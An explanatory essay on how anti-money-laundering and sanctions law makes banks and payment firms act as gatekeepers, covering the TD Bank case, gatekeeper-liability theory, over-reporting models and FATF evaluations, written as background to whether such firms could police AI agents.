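# How banks and payment firms are made to enforce the law, and whether they could police AI agents

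## How the law turns banks and payment firms into enforcers

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and many other businesses to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report anything suspicious to the state. Sanctions law forbids dealings with people, companies and countries that a government has listed. Under both, private firms do most of the checking at their own expense, and a firm that checks badly can expect a fine and occasionally a criminal conviction.

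Lawyers call a firm in this position a gatekeeper. *The New Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article about how regulators make some companies police others, cites the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman for the idea that gatekeepers are third parties that can "prevent misconduct by withholding support". Obliged firms are a narrower group, the businesses that have legal anti-money-laundering duties. Banks are the main example, but the group also includes brokers, money transmitters and crypto exchanges.

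An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can act on the world, for instance by buying things. The arrangement matters for AI because these agents ordinarily have to pay through the same banks and payment firms as everybody else. Whether those firms could identify, limit or stop an agent depends a good deal on what they can already see and block.

### Two payments and the firms that see them

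Corran Tile, an invented company with four employees in New Jersey, imports ceramic tiles from a factory near Izmir, Turkey. It owes the factory $48,000 and must pay in dollars.

Ana Corran, who runs the company, sends the instruction to her own bank, a small local one. This bank knows more about the payer than any other firm in the chain. It has the company's papers and several years of account history, and it can call Ana to ask for the invoice. It has no account relationship with the factory's bank in Turkey, so it passes the dollars to a large New York bank that does. The New York bank acts as a correspondent bank, meaning that it holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments for that bank in the correspondent's own currency. The New York bank adds $48,000 to the Turkish bank's account and notifies it over Swift, a network that carries payment messages but holds no money. The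 Turkish bank then credits the factory.

The New York bank has never dealt with Corran or the factory. It sees two names, two account numbers, usually some addresses, an amount, and a line of text that might read "invoice 3117". Based on that information, it can hold the payment or send it back. It can also close the Turkish bank's account, which would cut off every customer of the Turkish bank from that route for dollar payments. The Turkish bank knows the factory well but knows Corran only as a name.

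Much therefore depends on the information sent with a payment. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau in charge of these rules. Its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* lists verifying and recording wire transfers among the duties that Congress added in the early 1990s. This duty applies only to transfers above a threshold. In 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to lower that threshold sharply for cross-border payments and to cover cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

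A card purchase passes through several firms between the buyer and the seller. Suppose a homeowner buys $600 of tiles on Corran's website. The site sends the card details, often through a processor that handles the technical side, to Corran's acquiring bank, which gives the seller access to card payments. The acquiring bank sends a request over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuing bank, which gave the homeowner her card. The issuing bank approves or declines the request within seconds, and the money is transferred later.

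The issuing bank knows the homeowner and her spending habits, and it sees Corran's name, its line of trade and the amount of the purchase. It can decline the purchase or cancel her card. The acquiring bank knows what Corran says it sells, how much it sells and how many buyers dispute their charges. It knows almost nothing about the homeowner, but it can end Corran's card sales altogether. The network carries the messages of all its member banks. It usually has contracts with those banks, not with the seller or the buyer, so it acts on a seller by putting pressure on the acquiring bank. None of these firms ordinarily sees the goods that are shipped.

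One company can fill several of these roles. American Express issues cards and runs a network, and its banking unit has anti-money-laundering duties, as any bank does. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reported that US regulators fined the company in 2026 for allegedly failing to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade.

### Why states went through the banks

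Money laundering is handling the proceeds of crime in a way that hides where they came from. FinCEN divides it into placement, when the dirty money enters the financial system; layering, when it moves through accounts to create confusion; and integration, when further transactions make it look clean. An importer is useful for this. If Corran were crooked, it could bank drug cash as shop takings, wire it abroad against invoices for tiles that nobody shipped, and bring it home as a loan from a foreign investor. Honest importers routinely make transactions that look the same.

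Police need records to catch financial crime, and banks hold those records. For that reason Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, which reduces secrecy despite its name. *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap's history and critique of the American system, recounts how Congress heard at its hearings that powerful individuals and corporations were using secret foreign accounts to get round US law. The Act made banks keep records of their customers' accounts and transactions and report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Congress has never raised that figure, so for more than fifty years inflation alone has extended the reporting duty to transactions worth less in real terms.

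The banks immediately objected, questioning whether the state could properly use them as its tools, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued over privacy. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in split decisions in the 1970s. Judge and Kashyap note that the whole system still rests on those rulings, although technology has since greatly changed how much a person's payments reveal.

At this stage a bank only had to file the required reports, without judging its customers. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime, banned "structuring" (splitting a sum into smaller ones to stay under the reporting threshold) and required banks to set up procedures for their own compliance. A 1992 law made suspicious activity reports compulsory, according to FinCEN's official timeline. Banks now had to judge whether their customers' conduct was suspicious, and a regulator could later find that judgment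 wrong.

Pressure on banks also pushed dirty money elsewhere. Congress responded in 1994 by requiring money transmitters and similar businesses to register with FinCEN. According to Judge and Kashyap, supervision of these businesses has stayed much weaker than supervision of banks, and their compliance seems weaker too.

None of this could work in one country alone, because authorities lost track of money once it crossed a border. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7 group of large economies, meeting in Paris, responded to the drug trade by creating the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the world's anti-money-laundering standards. FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), cites a United Nations estimate of $300 billion in worldwide drug proceeds for 1987, and argues that taking away the profits was the most effective way to stop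 the trade. FATF began with 16 members and agreed 40 Recommendations within a year. It now evaluates countries against them and lists those that fall short.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF added standards on terrorist finance, giving the system a second purpose. In the USA PATRIOT Act, Congress tightened customer identification rules, barred US institutions from dealing with foreign shell banks, required closer checks on foreign correspondent accounts and extended compliance programmes to all financial institutions. Bankers had long fought off a duty to carry out customer due diligence, but Judge and Kashyap observe that it now passed without meaningful resistance.

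Methods designed to detect money laundering may not suit terrorist finance. A drug business produces a lot of cash and has to put it somewhere, whereas a terrorist plot spends fairly small sums that may come from legal sources. FATF puts the cost of planning the 2001 attacks at an estimated $500,000. A bank looking for laundering asks where money came from, but to detect terrorist finance it has to guess where the money is going, and the sums may be no larger than an importer's payments in a busy quarter.

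### What an obliged firm must do

The details below are American, because the largest recent penalties are, but FATF's standards have spread the same duties to most of the world.

Corran's dealings with its bank begin with customer due diligence, which means finding out who a customer is, who owns it and what its business is. Bankers often call this "know your customer". Ana brings the company's registration papers, a tax number, her passport and a description of the business: tiles, one Turkish supplier, about $50,000 a month going abroad, hardly any cash. A bank officer opens the account or, in harder cases, passes the file to the compliance department. If the bank doesn't turn Corran away, it ends up with an account, a risk rating and, most useful later, an idea of what Corran's payments should look like. No official takes part in the decision, but regulators treat poor due diligence as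 an offence in its own right. The *Consent Order* (2024) against TD Bank from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, cites the due diligence rule separately from the rules on missing reports.

Companies can own companies, so the bank must also look for the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Suppose Ana owns 60 percent of Corran, and a Delaware company owned by her brother-in-law holds the rest. The bank should record both people. It verifies their identities but relies heavily on Ana's word for who owns what, which is an obvious weakness. A mistake here counts as a due diligence failure by the bank.

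The United States has been loosening this duty. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) summarises an order of February 2026 under which banks no longer have to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. A bank must still identify them when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the information the bank holds, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that in November FinCEN proposed further changes, on how often banks collect the information and on owners' immigration status. US companies also no longer have to report their owners to the government, under a final rule of August 2026 that Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) covers, so the questions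 Corran's bank asks matter more than before.

Transaction monitoring continues for as long as the account is open. Software compares payments with patterns that banks call scenarios, such as cash deposits just below $10,000 or money that arrives and leaves on the same day. In June, Corran sends $210,000 to a company in Dubai that it has never paid before. The payment doesn't fit Corran's size or stated business, so the software raises an alert. An analyst looks at the account, perhaps asks Ana, and learns that the factory has moved its sales office and that Corran is stocking up for a hotel contract. The analyst closes the alert with a note. If the answer had made no sense, she would have escalated the case to an investigator.

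The bank picks the scenarios and sets their sensitivity. If it makes them too sensitive, analysts have to review large numbers of innocent importers, but if it makes them too loose, they miss suspicious activity. Regulators judge the resulting programme against the bank's business and can penalise the bank if the programme as a whole is inadequate. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes an $80 million penalty that FinCEN imposed in March 2026 on the broker Canaccord Genuity, whose under-resourced programme did not match its risks. An April 2026 proposal, also covered in the survey, would limit most such actions to "significant or systemic" failures.

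If a case still looks wrong after investigation, the bank's compliance officers use the investigator's file to decide whether to send the state a suspicious activity report, a confidential report about a transaction that may involve crime. They need only suspicion, which is well short of proof. The report goes into a FinCEN database that investigators can search. The bank must not tell Ana about it, and the law protects the bank if she finds out and sues. The PATRIOT Act widened that protection, according to Judge and Kashyap. The separate report on cash above $10,000 is automatic and implies no suspicion of anybody.

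A safe harbour in the PATRIOT Act also protects banks that share suspicions about customers with one another. Gibson Dunn reports that, under new guidance from June 2026, a suspicion of fraud alone is enough to qualify for this protection. Sharing partly makes up for the fact that each firm sees only its own part of the payment chain.

Banks can be fined heavily for filing reports late or not at all. In October 2026 FinCEN assessed a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America, which admitted that it had wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act. According to the Treasury's announcement, reproduced in *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), the bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time and had weak checks on its foreign correspondent accounts. Newsday's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026) reports that only the settlements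 with the crypto exchange Binance in 2023 and with TD Bank in 2024 were larger.

For sanctions screening, the bank only has to check whether a party to the payment is on the sanctions list, which is a much simpler question. Corran's honesty doesn't matter. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list. Software compares the names of the payer, the payee and the banks with those on the list. Because spellings vary, it also looks for near matches, and staff clear the false ones by hand. If the factory's owner shares a name with a listed arms dealer, Corran's $48,000 is held while someone in New York compares dates of birth. Every bank along the route may run its own check on the same payment.

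When a match is true, the bank must freeze the money, or "block" it in the American term, and report the freeze to OFAC. The funds still belong to their owner, but they stay in a separate account until the government licenses their release or lifts the sanctions. Some sanctions forbid a payment without requiring a freeze, and in those cases the bank rejects the payment. A US bank can owe a civil penalty even for a forbidden payment that it let through by honest mistake, which largely explains why banks hold up so many innocent ones. In the same month as its larger penalty, Bank of America paid OFAC $11.6 million over apparent violations of several sanctions programmes, including those on Iran and Russia, Newsday reports.

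### Reporting, refusing and freezing

It is easy to run these three acts together, and a good deal of confusion about what banks can do comes from that.

When a bank reports Corran, the payment to Dubai still goes through, the account stays open, and Ana notices no change. Investigators may never read the report. If they do, they may want the account left open so that they can follow the money, and American police sometimes request this in writing. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, a bank that is suspicious of a payment can hold it while asking the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed.

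A bank can refuse Corran by declining a payment, turning down an application or closing the account. It can generally decide this itself, without proof of a crime, an official's approval or ever having filed a report. It may refuse because checking a small importer costs more than the account earns. Refusal therefore affects more people who aren't criminals than the bank's other measures do. If the bank closes the account, Ana gets her balance back and may look for another bank.

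A bank that knowingly keeps serving a criminal risks committing a crime itself. EagleBank, a lender whose favoured clients were running a cheque fraud, agreed in June 2026 to pay about $9.7 million. According to Gibson Dunn, its compliance staff had tried to close the accounts, but the chief executive and the chief credit officer had repeatedly overruled them.

The state decides when to freeze money, and the bank carries out that decision. A freeze needs a legal basis, such as a sanctions listing or a court order, and a bank's own doubts about Ana are not enough. If the money is frozen, Corran gets neither the payment nor its money back.

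Most of an obliged firm's daily work, from copying passports to filing suspicious activity reports, produces information. A payment stops only when a bank refuses it or the law requires the bank to freeze or reject it.

### TD Bank

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, the American business of the Canadian group Toronto-Dominion and then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and to launder money. It was the first US bank to plead guilty to a laundering conspiracy. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the Justice Department's account as published by the IRS, describes a failure in each of the duties above.

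The problem began with the budget, which senior executives held to what employees called a "flat cost paradigm", meaning that spending was not to rise each year even as profits and risks did. From 2014 until late 2022 the bank added no new monitoring scenarios, and it launched services such as the payment app Zelle without making sure that the monitoring covered them. It deliberately excluded most cheques, all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the system behind most American wage and bill payments) and many other types of transaction from automatic monitoring. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

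That figure covers everything that went unmonitored, and nearly all of it must have been wages, rent and ordinary trade. Prosecutors traced more than $670 million in laundered money through three networks. One brought in over $470 million, largely as cash deposits into accounts in other people's names, and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 so that they would keep processing the deposits. A jewellery business passed nearly $120 million through shell accounts before TD reported it. A third scheme laundered about $39 million by depositing money in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia, with the help of five TD employees who issued the cards. Because the monitoring was missing, no one can say how much more was laundered.

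Bank staff could have spotted some of this without software. According to FinCEN, Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty to laundering drug money, often carried his cash into branches in bags. TD failed to name him in more than 500 cash reports covering over $400 million. Across the whole case, FinCEN found that TD had wilfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. TD also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

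The Justice Department obtained a criminal fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million, and FinCEN imposed a civil penalty of $1.3 billion. The Federal Reserve and the OCC added penalties that counted towards those sums (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), so the total was a little over $3 billion, more than the roughly $2.3 billion the American bank had earned in all of 2023. The bank also accepted five years of probation and outside monitors for up to four years.

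This was a heavy deterrent, but a slow one. FinCEN had already penalised TD in 2013 over suspicious activity reports, and for the next decade regulators and the bank's auditors kept raising concerns about its monitoring while the bank kept holding down costs. Individuals have been punished too, though those taken to court have been fairly junior. Ni's *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme* (2026) reports that two former mid-level employees received prison sentences in July 2026. TD is still fixing the problems. According to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026), the bank spent $561 million on this work in 2026 and expects to spend another $350 million to $400 million in 2027.

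## When making an intermediary liable works

Fining a bank for its customer's crime needs justification, since the bank didn't plan the crime and usually earned little from it. Most later writers start from the argument Reinier Kraakman set out in *Gatekeepers* (1986). He asked when the law should impose liability on people who could have prevented misconduct but were neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries.

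Punishing the wrongdoer is the ordinary approach, but it works badly if the wrongdoer is abroad, can't be identified or has no money. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) explains how the law handles employees who have too little money. An employee who could never pay for the damage he might do has too little reason to be careful, so the law makes his employer pay, and the employer then supervises him. Gatekeeper liability extends this idea to firms outside the wrongdoer's organisation, which can threaten to withhold their goods or services much as an employer can threaten to sack someone.

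MacCarthy's *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (2010) describes a related argument, that internet intermediaries are the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Governments struggle to find wrongdoers online, whereas a payment firm already monitors its own system.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman thought that firms able to help prevent misconduct should have to do so only under four conditions, which Zittrain (2006) quotes in full in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. First, the misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer can be enough to deter it. Second, the firm must lack adequate reasons of its own to step in. Third, it must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or which other suppliers are available. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get it to detect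 the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent people, because a firm that has to suspect everyone has worse relations with its honest customers.

Money laundering meets some of these conditions more easily than others. It is serious, and the people behind it are often out of reach. Banks also have little motive of their own to stop it. A bank that has to refund purchases on stolen cards loses money to card fraud and will try to prevent it unprompted, but a launderer brings in deposits and pays fees. It is much less certain that banks can stop laundering reliably and at a reasonable cost, and most of the calculations in the rest of this section address those two conditions.

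Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, doubts that anyone can show that the conditions hold. Gatekeeper liability supplements the punishment of individuals and companies, so its defenders have to prove that the combination deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Tuch calls this difficult if not impossible, at least when the audience is wary of new liability, though he supports one such addition, described below. The objection is fair, but it has less force where the state has little hope of catching the wrongdoer directly.

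Kraakman distinguished a gatekeeper from a whistleblower, who tells the authorities about misconduct. *Beyond Liability* (Cunningham 2007) draws this distinction for accountants and lawyers. A gatekeeper has a duty to monitor and can withhold its support, often without telling anyone why. If it lets the misconduct through, it can be liable for the misconduct itself, not just for failing to report it. Kraakman also distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does.

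Banks can play all three roles. The New York correspondent bank in the tile example is a bouncer when it checks Corran's name against the sanctions list. Corran's own bank knows enough to act as a chaperone, and either bank is a whistleblower when it files a suspicious activity report. A duty to report is easier to enforce in one respect, because it applies at the first suspicion, before a valued client relationship has had time to bias anyone's judgment. For that reason, two other legal scholars, Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, propose extending a reporting duty modelled on anti-money-laundering rules to lawyers, accountants and investment banks.

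Tuch supports their proposal but sees a problem with the immunity that goes with it. If reporting its suspicions protects an investment bank from liability for the fraud, the bank has less reason to keep investigating. If it doesn't, the report becomes evidence that the bank saw the warning signs, and the bank has to investigate harder than before.

### Firms that police other firms

Traditional gatekeepers are paid by the people they are supposed to check, so an auditor that refuses to sign a company's accounts may lose the company to another auditor.

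Rory Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes a way round this, in which regulators make large companies police the businesses that depend on them. The Federal Trade Commission has required Facebook to monitor app developers' privacy safeguards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered American Express to monitor outside debt collectors and call centres for deceptive practices, and BP has to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms. Van Loo calls these companies "enforcer-firms". Their contracts let them inspect the other business, and they must pressure or punish it if they find a violation. The enforcer-firm is usually the client, or at least a partner that the other business needs to keep; a call centre that loses American Express, for example, may not find another customer of that size.

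Payment firms differ in how much they depend on the customers they police. A bank earns its money from its customers, as an auditor does, and may protect a favoured one, as EagleBank did. A small importer has no such influence over its bank, which would hardly notice losing it. A card network is in an even stronger position, because most online shops need to accept cards and the network doesn't need any particular shop.

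The enforcer-firm's power is also the main objection to it. A regulator that writes a rule usually has to publish a draft and take comments, and the people affected can challenge the rule in court. A company can drop a supplier without going through either process, and Van Loo warns that a poorly designed scheme would give companies a great deal of unaccountable power. He also sees some advantages in using these companies, since they often sell directly to the public, which may make them more responsive to it, and regulators already supervise them. He thinks the arrangement is too new to judge firmly.

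### Networks with a few hubs

Some firms are hard to avoid because of their place in a network. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why networks of trade, finance and communication tend to end up with a few very well-connected members, or hubs. A new bank joining a messaging system will prefer the one that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Hubs also learn from the business that passes through them. A rival to an established hub has to offer a better service and also persuade many users to move at about the same time.

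Companies built these hubs to save costs or win markets, but a government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can gather information from what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everybody else. It can also cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The national-security site Lawfare gives Swift as an example of both. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used Swift's data to find organisations funding terrorists, and in 2012 it joined Europe in pressing Swift to disconnect Iranian banks.

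Farrell and Newman argue that to use a hub, a government needs both legal authority over it and domestic institutions that let the government give the necessary orders. The United States and its allies had both for financial messaging. For the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the institutions to demand that they cut other countries off.

Farrell and Newman exclude from their argument markets in which many suppliers sell a commodity without needing a shared network. A government can't control the sale of ceramic tiles by pressuring one tile shop, but it might by pressuring the few firms through which all tile shops get paid. Kraakman's condition about market alternatives is therefore easiest to meet at a hub.

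### When a bank refuses a customer

A bank that is deciding whether to keep a customer has to set the profit from the account against the possible fine. In its simplest form, it should refuse when

*chance the customer is illicit × chance of being caught × fine > profit from the account*

Suppose an account brings in $2,000, the fine for serving a criminal is $10 million, and the authorities catch the bank 5 percent of the time when it serves one. These numbers, like those in all the later calculations, are illustrations, not estimates. A customer who is certainly a criminal costs the bank an expected $500,000 in fines. The bank should therefore refuse anyone whose chance of being a criminal is more than $2,000 divided by $500,000, which is 0.4 percent, or one in 250. At that threshold, 249 of every 250 customers are lawful.

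The bank turns them all away because the fine is very large compared with what an ordinary account earns, not because it is irrational or prejudiced. The result is over-compliance, which means refusing lawful business because that is safer or cheaper than checking.

Small customers are the most likely to lose their accounts. If Corran's account earns the bank $200 instead of $2,000, the threshold falls to one in 2,500, so the bank may drop Corran while keeping a larger importer that is just as risky. Doubling the fine halves the threshold for everybody. The bank's calculation leaves out what the account is worth to the customer. Ana might lose her business if she can't pay the factory, but the bank loses only its $2,000. Kraakman wanted lawmakers to count this harm to innocent people, which a bank has little reason to consider.

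Banks can keep many of these customers if checking them is cheap enough. Suppose a bank could spend $500 to find out for certain whether a customer was a criminal. If the account earned $2,000, the check would be worthwhile for almost any customer whose risk of being a criminal was above about one in 1,000, and the bank would keep those who passed. An account that earned only $200 wouldn't cover the check, so the bank would refuse the customer. Real checks are less certain, but the comparison explains why making checks cheaper may protect lawful customers better than telling banks to be fair.

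The rule is crude in other ways too. Regulators usually fine a bank for a bad compliance programme rather than for a single customer, so no compliance officer can really attribute a $10 million fine to one customer. The form of liability also matters. A bank can keep more customers if making reasonable checks protects it from a fine. Checks protect it less where it can be fined even for an honest mistake, as under American sanctions law.

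Strict liability can discourage a firm from looking for wrongdoing. Kraakman's 1998 survey describes Jennifer Arlen's argument that a firm may monitor less if what it finds can be used to convict it. Cunningham sees something similar among auditors, who have long resisted committing to detect fraud, partly because once they show they can do it, they may be liable for doing it badly.

American law took nearly the opposite approach to internet platforms. According to Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability*, courts and legislatures feared that liability would chill innovation and restrict users' access, and assumed that platforms had enough commercial reason to police themselves. So platforms escape almost all liability for what bad actors do on them. The refusal rule partly supports the fear about access, but the rule also depends heavily on the size of the fine and doesn't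 justify setting the fine at zero.

### Why most alerts are wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the bank knows each customer's risk. In practice, much of what it knows comes from monitoring software, and even good software produces mostly false alarms when the activity it is meant to detect is rare.

Suppose a monitor screens a million transactions, of which 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are illicit. If it catches 80 percent of these, it raises 800 correct alerts and misses 200 illicit transactions. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 999,000 lawful transactions, it adds 19,980 false alerts. The analysts then receive 20,780 alerts, of which only about 3.8 percent are correct.

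A monitor that caught every illicit transaction would raise the share of alerts that are right only to 4.8 percent. Halving the rate of false alarms instead would raise it to 7.4 percent. For half of the alerts to be right, a monitor that catches 80 percent of illicit transactions could flag no more than about 0.08 percent of lawful ones, or one in 1,250. That is very hard when an honest importer's payments look so much like a dishonest one's.

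This is why banks have analysts review the software's alerts before reporting them to the state. If the analysts clear nine in ten of the false alerts and wrongly clear one in ten of the true ones, they pass on 720 true cases and 1,998 false ones, so about 26 percent of the reports are right. Investigators can work with that, but the review takes a great deal of labour and misses 80 true cases.

An analyst who is about to clear an alert also has to consider that the bank may be fined if the alert turns out to be true. Reporting a false alert only takes the bank some time to fill in a form, and nobody complains.

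### More reports and less information

The economist Előd Takáts studied how that imbalance affects the whole system. His paper *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) argues that high fines can make banks send more reports that contain less information. The title refers to the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught the villagers to ignore him. One of the real cases behind the paper was a report that wrongly put Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, under suspicion of money laundering.

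In the model, a bank pays to monitor a transfer and gets a signal that is often right but never certain. It then decides whether to report the transfer. The government sees only whether the bank reported it, because a short form can't convey everything the bank knows. The government uses the reports to decide where to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transfer the bank did not report, but never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

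In a made-up example of this mechanism, a bank handles 1,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering. Its signal is right nine times in ten, so it finds 180 transfers suspicious, 90 of them laundering and 90 lawful. The other 820 look fine, but 10 of them are also laundering. Monitoring costs $50 per transfer, and each report costs $100.

If the bank reports only the 180 transfers, half of its reports are right. The government concentrates on those and finds out the truth about 41 percent of them and 1 percent of the other transfers, so it catches about 37 of the 100 launderers.

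A transfer that looks fine has a 10 in 820 chance of being laundering, and the government would discover the laundering only 1 percent of the time. If the fine is below $820,000, keeping quiet is cheaper for the bank than filing a $100 report. If the fine is higher, the bank does better to report all 820 such transfers too. The government then gets 1,000 reports, of which a tenth are right. It already knew that a tenth of all transfers were laundering, so it learns nothing from the reports. If it gets to the truth about 82 transfers, the same number as before, it catches only 8 launderers instead of 37.

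A fine can also be too low. Well below about $76,000, the bank in this example would save money by paying the occasional fine instead of monitoring. Takáts's central result is that fines are useful only within a range, neither too low nor too high. In his model, a fine above the range is worse for society than no fine, because the government learns nothing in either case but the bank wastes money on monitoring and reporting.

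This contradicts the economist Gary Becker's well-known argument for making penalties as severe as possible. Takáts answers that Becker was writing about criminals, whereas the banks in Takáts's model are honest informants. A severe penalty changes what these banks report, but they aren't committing a crime that it could deter.

His first remedy is therefore to lower the fines. The second is to charge banks a fee for each report. The fee discourages a bank from reporting weak suspicions, and it charges the bank for making other reports harder to pick out. A fee can also help when no fine alone would work. If monitoring in the example cost $1,000 a transfer, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. With a fee of $50 a report, a fine of about $1.2 million would make it monitor but report only the suspicious transfers.

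Takáts recommends lowering fines as laundering becomes more harmful. When the harm grows, the government has good reason to investigate more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught. If the government in the example doubles its investigations, the highest useful fine drops from $820,000 to $410,000. A $500,000 fine that used to work would now lead banks to file far too many reports. Takáts concludes that raising fines under the PATRIOT Act was an understandable mistake.

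Cunningham proposes adding rewards instead of adjusting the penalties. He hopes that the auditors and lawyers who check companies' financial reports would take on tasks they now avoid for fear of liability if they were paid for effective work. Rewarding banks for reports that prove useful would have some of the same effect as Takáts's fee, because it would make a good report worth more to the bank than a bad one.

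The evidence for crying wolf is mixed. Takáts points out that American fines and reports had both risen over the preceding decade while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. Regulators had also complained of "defensive filing". These observations fit the model, but prosecutions can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of reports.

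Better data come from Italy, where *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the number and quality of banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure on a bank can evidently produce real information. Perhaps the pressure on the Italian banks was still within the useful range, or perhaps banks learn things from an inspection that they don't learn from a fine.

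The model's assumption about short forms is also open to doubt. If a bank says how suspicious it is and why, investigators can sort a thousand reports and start with the worst. The database also remains useful long after banks file the reports, because a detective who already has a name can search for it without reading everything else. Excessive reporting does the most damage when investigators rely on the reports to decide where to start.

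### How many firms have to refuse

An intermediary that refuses to serve a wrongdoer stops him only if nobody else will serve him. Kraakman wrote in 1998 that how well gatekeepers prevent deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid the honest ones.

Suppose each seller of a product has a 0.9 probability of turning a wrongdoer away, independently of the others. With three sellers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. With fifty, it falls to about 0.5 percent, so the wrongdoer is almost certain to find a seller, and on average he needs about ten attempts. Those attempts might take a person a few weeks of filling in forms, but an AI agent could make them in an afternoon.

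Even if all fifty sellers refused 99 percent of the time, the wrongdoer would still succeed in about two cases out of five. To keep him out nine times in ten, each seller would have to refuse about 99.8 percent of the time. It is much easier to find a stage with only three firms than to reach that rate, which is why the concentration of the acquiring banks behind online sellers matters so much.

Extra firms make enforcement stronger, however, when a payment needs the consent of each one in turn. Corran's $48,000 has to pass through three banks. If each bank independently stopped an illicit payment only 30 percent of the time, the payment would get through all three about 34 percent of the time.

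The assumption that these checks are independent is often false. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a Virginia Law Review article on securities fraud, treats the lawyers, bankers and accountants on a deal as interdependent. Each may relax because the others are checking, in which case three banks in a row provide less protection than the calculation implies. Each may also hold information that looks harmless alone but would look suspicious when combined with what the others know, so the article recommends encouraging gatekeepers on the same deal to share information.

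Shared blacklists deliberately remove the independence between sellers' decisions. If all fifty sellers obey one list that includes 90 percent of wrongdoers, then 90 percent of wrongdoers get no service, regardless of how many sellers there are. A government sanctions list works this way for the firms legally bound to follow it, and private firms can build their own lists.

A shared blacklist also shuts out people who are on it by mistake. If it wrongly names 1 percent of lawful customers, they lose access to the whole market, and no seller has much reason to review their case. Practically every lawful customer would find a willing seller if fifty sellers each wrongly refused 1 percent of them, independently of the others. A shared blacklist therefore needs an appeal process far more than a single seller's decision does.

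The list also works only if every seller joins, because a single seller that ignores it can serve everyone on it. And it can only stop people the sellers recognise, so a wrongdoer who comes back with a new company and clean papers will be treated as a new customer.

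## How the Financial Action Task Force gets countries to adopt the rules

A launderer turned away by American banks can try a country whose banks ask fewer questions, just as a wrongdoer can get around a shared blacklist by finding one seller that ignores it. FATF therefore needs nearly every country to adopt its rules, including countries that see little need for them. It has no treaty behind it and can't fine anyone. It has only about 40 members, but about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

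Most of the others made that promise through one of nine regional bodies modelled on FATF, although they had little say in writing the standards. In a talk on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse called this a very unequal system.

### The standards and the evaluation

The 40 Recommendations set out the laws and institutions that countries should have. A country should criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, and require its banks to identify customers and report suspicious activity. It should also have a financial intelligence unit to receive and analyse those reports. FATF has since extended the standards to crypto firms.

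Officials from other countries check the results in a mutual evaluation. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, describes the steps. A team of about five experts, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and policing, studies the country's documents and then visits for about ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report at a meeting called the plenary. The plenary decides the final text, so a country can't settle its ratings with the assessors alone.

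The report rates a country separately on technical compliance, which is whether the required laws and institutions exist, and on effectiveness, which is whether they work. A country that orders its banks to report suspicious transactions may do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness if the banks file hardly any reports or the police never read them.

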